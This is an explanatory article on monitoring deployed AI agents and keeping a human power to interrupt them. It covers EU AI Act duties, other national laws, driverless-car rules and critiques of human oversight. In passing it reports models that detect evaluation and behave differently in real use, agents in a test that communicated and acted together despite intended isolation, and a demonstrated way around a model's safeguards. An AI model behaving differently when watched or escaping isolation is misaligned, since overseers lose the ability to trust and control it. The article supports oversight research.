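# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems and the human power to interrupt them

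## What the requirement asks for

Continuous monitoring with a human power of interruption is a proposed requirement for AI systems that take some decisions or actions without a person approving them first. The organisations responsible for such a system must monitor it for as long as it is in use and name people who can interrupt it when its behaviour changes unexpectedly.

Neither monitoring nor the power to interrupt began with AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces legal duties to make machines stoppable back to the railways. In 1893, the US Congress required interstate lines to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Software engineers were also monitoring programs in live use well before the current generation of AI. The kind of system being monitored is new. A train driver knows more or less everything a train can do, but an AI system may respond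 differently to the same input on two occasions, and its developers cannot list in advance everything it will do.

### Partial autonomy and who answers for it

A partially autonomous system makes some decisions or takes some actions by itself and leaves others to a person. For example, in a benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a day, an agent might decide 8,000 alone and refer the other 2,000 to staff. An agent here means an AI system that uses software tools or machines to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It can pay a claim itself, whereas a chatbot might only describe how to pay one.

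*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from ability, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. On this definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody looking. The split between 8,000 and 2,000 is therefore a choice that someone made and could change, not a measure of the agent's ability.

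Each of the 8,000 is a delegated decision, which an institution has handed to an AI system while remaining answerable for it. If the agent wrongly refuses a claimant, the claimant's complaint is against the office. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company that developed and supplied the agent is the provider. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines both terms, and one organisation can have both roles, as when an office builds its own agent.

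The overseer is the person assigned to watch the system in use, with authority to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an organisation has to create this role deliberately by designating someone, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They add that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out.

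### Testing before release and monitoring in use

Providers commonly test a system before they release it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call such tests valuable but explain why they are not enough. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which do not reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can yield different outputs, so one good result does not guarantee another. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

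Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing data on how a system behaves in real use, for as long as people use it. Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement as monitoring once a system is in even partial operation. Drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they identify six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people and the system interact, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has on human wellbeing. The requirement depends most on the first, but it needs the others too, because an agent may apply every benefit rule correctly and still send letters that recipients can't understand.

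Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems is a young practice. Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what exactly to monitor, and one added that it was also unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was found. The requirement pairs monitoring with a power to intervene because monitoring alone doesn't change what the system does next.

### What a person can do about a running system

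"Human control" covers several quite different acts.

| Act | What happens | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person permits an action before the agent takes it | No payment leaves until a caseworker confirms it |
| Override | A person rejects or reverses one output while the system keeps running | A caseworker turns one refusal into a grant, and the agent moves on to the next claim |
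| Pause | A person suspends the system and may resume it | Claims wait in a queue while staff look into a fault |
| Shutdown | A person ends the system's operation | Staff take on all 10,000 claims, or the office falls behind |
| Withdrawal from the market | The provider or an authority ends the supply of the system | No further office can obtain the agent |

Pausing and shutting down are both forms of interruption, which means halting a system while it is operating. An override is not. The difference matters when the system itself is at fault, because a caseworker who corrects one wrong refusal does not fix what caused it.

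In the EU's terms, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new users, while a recall takes it back from deployers who already have it or disables its use. Such measures can affect more users than they target. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it cut off access for everyone. An office whose agent ran on one of those models would have lost it even if the agent had handled every claim correctly.

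A halted system should end up in a safe state, in which neither the system nor its unfinished work causes further harm. Whoever halts it needs stop authority, the recognised power to order the interruption. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" mainly because it describes a device but not who may use it or on what evidence.

### Approving every action, or supervising a system that runs unless stopped

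Supervision differs from approval because a supervised system continues when the person does nothing, whereas a system that needs approval waits.

This distinction is usually traced to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Steering a mechanical arm by hand through murky water over a slow, noisy connection is hard, so it made sense to let a computer on the vehicle handle short stretches of the job while a person watched and took over when necessary.

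At the bottom of the scale the person does the whole job. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level seven it does the whole job and then reports what it did, and by level ten it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. If the person isn't paying attention, the action is delayed at level five but goes ahead at level six.

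The benefits agent operates at about level seven for its 8,000 claims, since it decides first and reports afterwards. Interrupting it can therefore protect only later claims, not the one just decided.

Later scales have kept the idea and changed the number of steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) follows the line from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving, and then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role:

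- an operator directs everything the agent does;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the work;
- a consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads;
- an approver gives a green light only in specified risky situations;
- an observer watches, with an emergency off switch as the one remaining control.

The benefits office spans more than one level, because its staff still decide the 2,000 referred claims but only observe the other 8,000. A single label for the whole system would hide the fact that nobody reviews those 8,000 claims before they are paid or refused.

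If a person had to approve every claim, the office would lose much of what it gained by using an agent. At three minutes for a proper check, 8,000 claims a day would take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. Approval wouldn't guarantee scrutiny either, because of automation bias. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes this as over-trusting an automated system that has been reliable in the past.

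### Why behaviour changes after release

A behaviour change is a difference between what a system does in use and what its testers saw or its users expected. It can happen without a malfunction, often because the conditions around the software have changed while the software runs as before.

New kinds of input are the clearest case. If a large employer closes, thousands of people might apply with pay records that end in a type of lump sum that was rare in the test data. The agent has to handle those claims, though nobody has checked how it does so. Gaube and colleagues list this gradual loss of fit, which engineers call model drift, among the risks that oversight has to catch.

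Model updates are another cause. The provider can replace the agent's model with a newer one that is better on average but worse at, say, reading handwritten rent agreements. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was a strain to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before using it.

Sometimes the model stays the same while its tools or instructions change. For example, an official might rewrite one line of an agent's instructions to speed up urgent cases, and the agent might then start treating half of all cases as urgent. Or someone may rename a field in a database the agent uses. Agents that keep notes between sessions have a slower version of the same problem, since the notes they stored last month affect what they do today.

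Interaction with other systems is harder to foresee, because each system may pass its own tests. The benefits agent might treat a warning from another department's fraud software as proof, and that software might then count each refusal as evidence of fraud. Perez describes a real and much larger case from July 2026, when some 1,200 agents began to communicate and act together during an internal test at the AI company OpenAI, which had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

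Finally, users adapt. Claimants learn which phrases lead to a quick decision and repeat them, until the phrases no longer distinguish one case from another. Caseworkers who have seen the agent get things right for months raise fewer doubts with their superiors. Rao and colleagues say that monitors struggle to capture these feedback loops between people and AI. There is less evidence on them than on the other causes.

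### One claim, from form to payment

A woman who has lost some of her working hours applies for housing support at ten in the morning. The agent processes her claim in seconds. It reads her income, rent and household size from the form, checks them against the tax authority's payroll record, finds that the figures agree, applies the eligibility rules and grants the claim. The office wants a person to decide claims above a set amount, but this one is below it, so the agent schedules the payment and sends a letter.

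The log holds the time, the claim number, the versions of the model and its instructions, each query and its answer, the rule the agent applied, the decision, and the reason for not referring the claim to staff. Normally nobody reads it. Caseworkers see the 2,000 referred claims. The overseer sees the day's totals (grants, refusals, referrals) and any alarms from monitoring software. An analyst may look for trends over weeks, and a compliance officer may sample decisions to check that they were lawful. These last three roles roughly match Gaube and colleagues' division between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The provider sees only what the office passes on and what its own servers record, and the claimant sees only a letter.

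The power to halt the agent is just as unevenly spread. The woman can only appeal the decision on this claim. A caseworker can override that decision but cannot stop the agent. The overseer can pause the agent for the whole office. Technical staff can cut its access to the payment system, which stops the payments but perhaps not the letters. The provider can switch off a model version for every customer at once.

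Now suppose the tax authority's system starts to report yearly instead of monthly pay for some employers, and the agent reads the yearly figure as a month's income. The agent then wrongly refuses 400 claims a day. Each log entry looks correct, with a figure, a rule and a conclusion that follows from them. The fault shows only in the total number of refusals, which rises from 1,600 to 2,000 a day.

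How much harm this does depends on the detection delay, the time between a behaviour change and the alarm. A delay of three working days would mean 1,200 wrongly refused households. A more sensitive monitor might raise the alarm sooner, but with a higher false alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that it flags as suspect. At a rate of 1 per cent, staff would have to review about 80 acceptable decisions on a normal day. When the overseer pauses the system, some claims will be half finished, with the letter sent but the payment not yet scheduled.

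### Three views and five questions

Supporters of a legal duty, including Perez, argue that the law should require organisations to keep a way to stop deployed AI systems and should specify who may use it. Sceptics argue that human supervisors give false assurance. Gaube and colleagues also see this danger whenever people are responsible for harm but lack the power to prevent it. Others would leave continuous monitoring to software and bring people in when it raises an alarm.

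Five questions divide these views:

- Can monitoring detect a change that nobody foresaw before it does much harm?
- Can a person, once alerted, understand the change and act in time?
- Does an interrupted system reach a safe state, or does the halt do damage of its own?
- Who should hold stop authority: the overseer, the deployer, the provider or the state?
- Does supervision earn public trust in delegated decisions?

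## The case for a legal duty to monitor and to keep a stop

The case for a legal requirement starts with the limits of testing, because an agent that does well in one place may do badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a low-stakes example. Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's own offices, and the machine lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better. The same system then ran a machine for different customers at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

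Someone has to keep monitoring an AI system after release, but that alone doesn't justify a law, because companies have their own reasons to notice when a product fails. The argument for a law depends on who is harmed by the failure. A shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot can buy elsewhere, and the store loses the sale. A woman applying for housing support did not choose the benefits office's AI agent and cannot apply to another office. If the agent wrongly refuses her, she loses money that the office saves, at least for a while.

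This weakens the office's incentive to pay for monitoring. Suppose a better monitor costs €100,000 a year and catches one fault a year two working days sooner. If the fault is like the misread pay records, which led the agent to wrongly refuse 400 claims a day, the monitor spares 800 households a wrongful refusal. If each household would have lost €500 before someone corrected the error, the monitor saves them €400,000 in total. If one in four would have appealed, and an appeal costs the office €100, the monitor saves the office only €20,000, so a manager looking only at the office's budget would not buy it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality, and externalities are a standard reason for regulation. A legal duty also keeps rivals from undercutting careful providers by skipping monitoring.

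The size of the shortfall in practice is harder to estimate. Embarrassment, lawsuits and elections push organisations to spend more than their own savings would justify, but company policies give some evidence that this push is too weak. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold a model, or to halt its development, but no commitment to keep a means of interrupting a model already in use. Microsoft's general standard of 2022 goes further by requiring the company's developers to make sure that overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system, and to state how long a rollback takes to reach every user. But it assumes that a means of interruption exists and does not require anyone to build one.

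A company may be able to stop a model even if its policy doesn't commit it to keeping that ability. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in June 2026 without having written such a commitment. But outsiders lack a promise they could hold a company to, and on this point the argument from incentives is more convincing than the evidence for it.

The comparison with older industries strengthens the case for a legal duty. Perez notes that an airline doesn't build its aircraft but can challenge the manufacturer because it has its own engineers and monitors its own flight data. The law also requires incidents to be reported and provides an investigator independent of both the airline and the manufacturer. The deployer of an AI system, by contrast, cannot inspect the model and has to rely on the provider's account of it, so a duty on the deployer alone would fall on the party that knows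 less about the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can be burdensome enough to remove the reason for using an agent. This is a reason to reserve the strictest duties for systems that can do serious harm.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes this course by attaching most of its obligations to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is generally high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services, employment, education and migration among these areas. The benefits agent would almost certainly qualify as high-risk. Four articles of the Act contain most of the duty to monitor such systems and to keep a stop.

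*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, binds the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider builds some of them in and may leave others for the deployer to put in place. Either way, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

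- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse one of its outputs;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The first and last items together come close to a duty to monitor and to keep a stop. But Article 14 regulates design, so a provider could comply fully even if nobody ever used the stop button.

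The European Commission's text of *Article 26* places the duty to use the stop on the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and paragraph 5 requires it to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system's use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that enforces product rules. The deployer does not need proof that anyone has already been harmed. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

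Providers have their own duty to monitor a system throughout its lifetime. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, they must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance, from deployers or other sources, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring follows a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The article does not specify how often to check or which figures to track, so a good deal depends on the plan.

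Article 73 covers harm that has already happened. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, contains the definition of a serious incident. It is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
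- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider must report such an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

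The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this reporting as an early warning system for authorities. The warning is early for other deployers of the same system, but it comes too late for anyone the incident has already harmed.

### The amendment of July 2026

High-risk systems do not have to meet these obligations yet. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. According to its recitals, the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply the rules, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

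According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as the benefits agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before December 2027 stays exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. The Commission also has a new deadline of 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the Article 72 monitoring plan, including a template, which leaves the first providers three months to use it.

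An office that started using its agent in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before these duties applied. The exception for substantial modification might shorten that period. A substantial modification, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the model might well count. It is less clear whether an older system would come under the law if its behaviour changed unexpectedly while the software stayed the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification among the compliance problems peculiar to agents.

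### The misread pay records under the Act

Suppose the duties apply in full when the agent begins to misread the pay records. By then the provider should have supplied a way to pause the agent and described the oversight measures in its instructions. The office should have named and trained an overseer. As a public body, the office must also have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a study before use of who might suffer and what the office would do about it.

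On the first day refusals rise from 1,600 to 2,000. Whether the overseer must check that number depends largely on the instructions. If they require a daily check of the refusal rate, the office can hardly ignore a 25% increase, but if they cover only outages and error messages, it could monitor as instructed and miss the increase.

Once staff suspect what has happened, Article 26 requires the office to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authority. Overriding the wrong refusals one at a time would not be enough.

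It is less certain that this is a serious incident. Nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed. Someone would have to decide whether refusing housing support to 1,200 households over three working days breached an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. If it did, the provider must report it within 15 days. If the decisions were wrong but breached no such obligation, Article 73 might not apply.

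The reporting procedure would do little to limit the damage anyway. It allows 15 days for the report and seven for the authority's response, a total of 22 days, or about 15 working days. An agent left running for that long would wrongly refuse 6,000 households. The office's duty to suspend the agent is therefore their main protection under the Act.

If several offices use the same agent and share their data with the provider, the provider might see the problem sooner than the office, because refusals would rise in all of them at once. The claimants can contribute very little. They have a right to learn that the office used a high-risk system and to have its role in the decision explained. They can also complain to the market surveillance authority, but Perez observes that the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

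### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

The EU is unusual in having binding rules on halting AI systems. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, looking for a public power to order a halt, a duty on a private party to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the capacity to halt. Only seven contain any of these in binding form: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

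The proportion is not as bad as it sounds. The forty entries include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make the score seven out of 28. Some of the other entries, such as company policies and the OECD principles, could never have bound anyone. Perez also says the list is probably not exhaustive.

What the seven instruments stop matters more than their number. The Chinese measures mainly let regulators suspend a service that breaks the rules, often rules about content. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for everyone else. In Perez's reading, only three of the seven instruments reach a system in operation.

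| Law | Who stops the running system | Ground for stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer can interrupt it, and the deployer must suspend its use | Reason to consider that it may present a risk |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider, or a state agency by order | A serious incident |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The developer, provider or user, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body |

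Vietnam's law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. These responsibilities begin only after a serious incident. Developers and providers must then repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. State agencies can then require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment when necessary.

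The one exception is for systems already running when the law took effect. These have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. During that period, the authority may have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. This power to act on a risk alone is arguably the more useful one, but it lapses when the period ends.

Korea's older act, which dates from 2020 in its present form, by contrast allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown before any harm has occurred. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company could receive a valid request and have no means of carrying it out.

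A newer Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026. Operators covered by its safety duties must monitor for safety accidents and respond to them, and providers of high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation, and the law adds no power to halt a running system directly. It allows funding for research into how the older act's emergency shutdown might work, which suggests the function is not ready for use.

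The three laws would treat the benefits office differently. EU law requires a deployer to act on a well-founded suspicion. In Vietnam, someone would first have to classify the wrong refusals as a serious incident. Korea's emergency power would probably never apply, because a household that loses its rent money is not usually in imminent danger of bodily harm.

### Monitoring driverless cars

Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Driving should be included because its regulators have built an approval system around monitoring in use. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

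UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving software. They must also continuously monitor how their vehicles perform on real roads and report the results. Each vehicle must carry a device that records safety-relevant data, and the software must drive at least as well as a competent human.

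This approach accounts for the limits of testing. A co-chair of the drafting group presented the texts at a meeting in March 2026, according to a summary reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The texts depend less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough.

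The regulation is not in force yet. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to be in force in about a month. The regulation will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries object, and a country that objects will not have to apply it.

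The driving rules leave less to the company's own judgement than the AI Act does. They have an auditor examine the safety management system, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Car regulators also have an easier job in one respect, because a collision is obvious, while recognising a breach of housing law can take legal analysis.

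Even here, the rules on stopping are less settled than the rules on monitoring. A work plan listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* includes the deactivation of driving systems among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that the next version include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. A software fault could affect thousands of cars on the same day, just as a faulty model version could affect every office that uses it.

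### What the EU text leaves open

The AI Act gives deployers a ground for suspending a system but doesn't specify how much evidence they need. Its phrase "reason to consider" could mean one strange decision or a month of bad figures. In the benefits office, 400 extra refusals in a day look alarming, but 100 might only mean that day's claims were weaker. A cautious office would suspend the agent and make 8,000 people a day wait, while a less cautious one would call the figures inconclusive and keep it running.

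Perez objects that the regulated parties judge their own conduct. The provider writes the instructions, the deployer follows them in monitoring the system, and the deployer decides whether it has seen enough to suspend use. The duty to suspend extends to risks that remain even when the deployer follows the instructions perfectly, but the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding those risks. In the survey, Perez found only two risk-based grounds that do not depend on the company's own view: Korea's ground of imminent harm and Vietnam's power over older systems.

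An open standard has some merit, because no single threshold would suit a benefits office, a hospital and a bank, and a fixed one would encourage deployers to ignore everything below it. In the guidance due in September 2027, the Commission could narrow the gap by asking providers to name in advance the changes that should lead to a suspension, but Article 72 does not require it to do so.

The Act also does not define "safe state". The meaning is often clear for a machine with moving parts. For the benefits agent, it could mean that the agent accepts no new claims, that it has also finished the ones it began, or that every letter already sent matches a payment. Perez found no other instrument that specifies the order of steps in a halt or what staff must preserve. The closest is a 2026 Chinese rule for human-like chatbot services, which requires a provider to store the relevant records when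 it restricts or stops its service because of a major security threat.

The Act also does not settle who may approve a restart, or on what evidence, and no instrument in Perez's survey regulates restarts. If the tax authority corrected its data feed at noon, the office could apparently switch the agent back on at one o'clock without checking whether it had misread anything else.

After the US government's order of June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around its models' safeguards, and access returned in stages until full release on 1 July. The restart was orderly, but no law had laid down its steps. Perez wants any official order stopping a system to state the conditions for resuming and to name who may certify that the company has met them.

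### Whether the Act suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act treats an AI system as a finished product with clear limits, stable risks and a fixed division of roles between provider and deployer. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions that people give it, and these can change every week. The firms that supply those tools are often neither providers nor deployers, so most of the Act's duties don't apply to them.

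Their more specific objection is that Article 14 assumes an overseer can follow what an agent is doing as it happens, and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast to follow, and some actions are irreversible. They add that emergency switches depend on people specifying in advance which events should trigger them, which is often impossible for an agent in an unfamiliar situation.

 

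The objection about triggers applies only to automatic switches. Article 14 calls for a stop that a person operates, and a person can react to something nobody listed beforehand if they notice it.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must design and describe oversight measures, but that nothing clearly obliges deployers to put them into practice. This is debatable, because Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, and those instructions must include the oversight measures. A court could well read the two provisions together and find that deployers must implement the measures. Until one does, a deployer that wants to save money can argue that it has no such duty.

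Nannini and colleagues respond to the broader criticism by arguing that the Act regulates what a system does, whatever its architecture. The Act's definition of an AI system covers varying levels of autonomy, adaptation after release and influence on physical or virtual environments, and an agent meets every part of it. Nannini and colleagues expect the technical standards to address agents too, although in early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

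They concede, however, that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. For critics, this confirms that the law doesn't fit the technology. A supporter of the duty could answer that the law is working as it should, because an office should not let an agent decide housing claims if nobody can trace how its behaviour changes. On this reading, the Act does cover agents, but some of them may not lawfully be sold for high-risk uses.

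That result depends on someone classifying the agent correctly and someone else enforcing the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent. They also report that the AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the Act. The July amendment gives the office more work. Orrick notes that the office now has sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

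## The argument that human supervisors give false assurance

Even if regulators fully enforced the AI Act, the outcome in the benefits office would still depend on a person noticing a problem and acting on it. Sceptics doubt that people can do this. They also argue that a law relying on such a person can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use.

Green (2021), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the most detailed case for this view. It surveys 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight when governments use algorithms. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news reports, and collected documents on two controversial kinds of American risk score. One predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and the other predicts whether the authorities in Allegheny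 County will have to take a child into care. The survey covers 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents on the risk scores. It was not a random sample, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide.

Green sorted the documents by their main principle:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are significant.
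- Fourteen stress human discretion. The developer of one risk score for courts, for example, emphasises that judges don't have to follow it.
- Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, by someone who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information as well.

### Why Green thinks the policies fail

An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm". Letting people override an algorithm is a more serious safeguard, but most of the research that Green reviews suggests that they do so in the wrong cases. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" oversight, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

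Green attributes these failures to agencies adopting algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then asking the same staff to check the predictions. But an evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff caught many of the algorithm's errors.

Green also concludes that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because, it reasoned, the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it has to be accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion doesn't ensure.

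This second conclusion is plausible but harder to establish. Green argues from cases and does not measure how many agencies would have given up a system if they could not have pointed to a human overseer.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

Human supervisors can give false assurance partly because lawmakers often require a person without stating that person's role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, and one person may fill several.

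| Role | Purpose | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A caseworker reverses a wrong refusal |
| Resilience | To take over from a failing system or stop it | The overseer pauses the agent |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A caseworker explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | To treat the people affected as people | A claimant can tell her story to someone |
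| Accountability | To have somebody who answers for the outcome | A named official is liable for wrong refusals |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk | The office's website mentions a human overseer |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Large payments wait for a signature |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | The office keeps staff whom the agent could replace |
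| Interface | To help people use the system | A clerk types in a claimant's answers |

Human supervisors need different powers depending on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas someone who explains decisions needs insight into them but no power to alter them. A person who is there only to take the blame needs no power. If a law requires "human oversight" without specifying the role, an office can choose the least demanding one, and nobody can tell whether the oversight has failed.

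Crootof and colleagues read the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as mixing corrective and dignitary aims. The final Article 14 still states the purpose of human oversight broadly, as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This uncertainty extends beyond the Act. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, observes that policymakers have made human oversight central to AI governance without making clear what the overseer should achieve.

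Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, wrote a 2026 commentary on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she argues that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and the tasks are ones that people do well. People are not good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can give a claimant a proper hearing.

### The person who absorbs the blame

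The human operator nearest a failure may take the blame for it, even if other people's decisions made it likely. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation, at their own expense.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane.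 The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the certification rules, which only required it to give the pilots a set amount of time to take over.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. But Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for robot accidents to a human in the loop. They also describe a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John McCain. The ship's navigation system had allowed the crew to transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

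Fink sees a similar gap in public administration. Leiden University reports her view that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the understanding nor the time to influence, which sets them up for failure. Her commentary on Article 14 looks at how effective oversight depends on the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment.

### A clerk with a stop button

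Suppose the benefits office appoints a clerk as overseer. The clerk's screen has a stop button and a running list of the agent's decisions, each with a one-line reason. The agent then starts reading yearly pay as monthly pay, and 400 extra refusals a day appear on the list. The reason given is "income above the limit", which is also the usual reason for a correct refusal. The pay figures are in a log that the clerk can't open, and the daily totals go to a manager. With 8,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, the clerk has 3.6 seconds for each.

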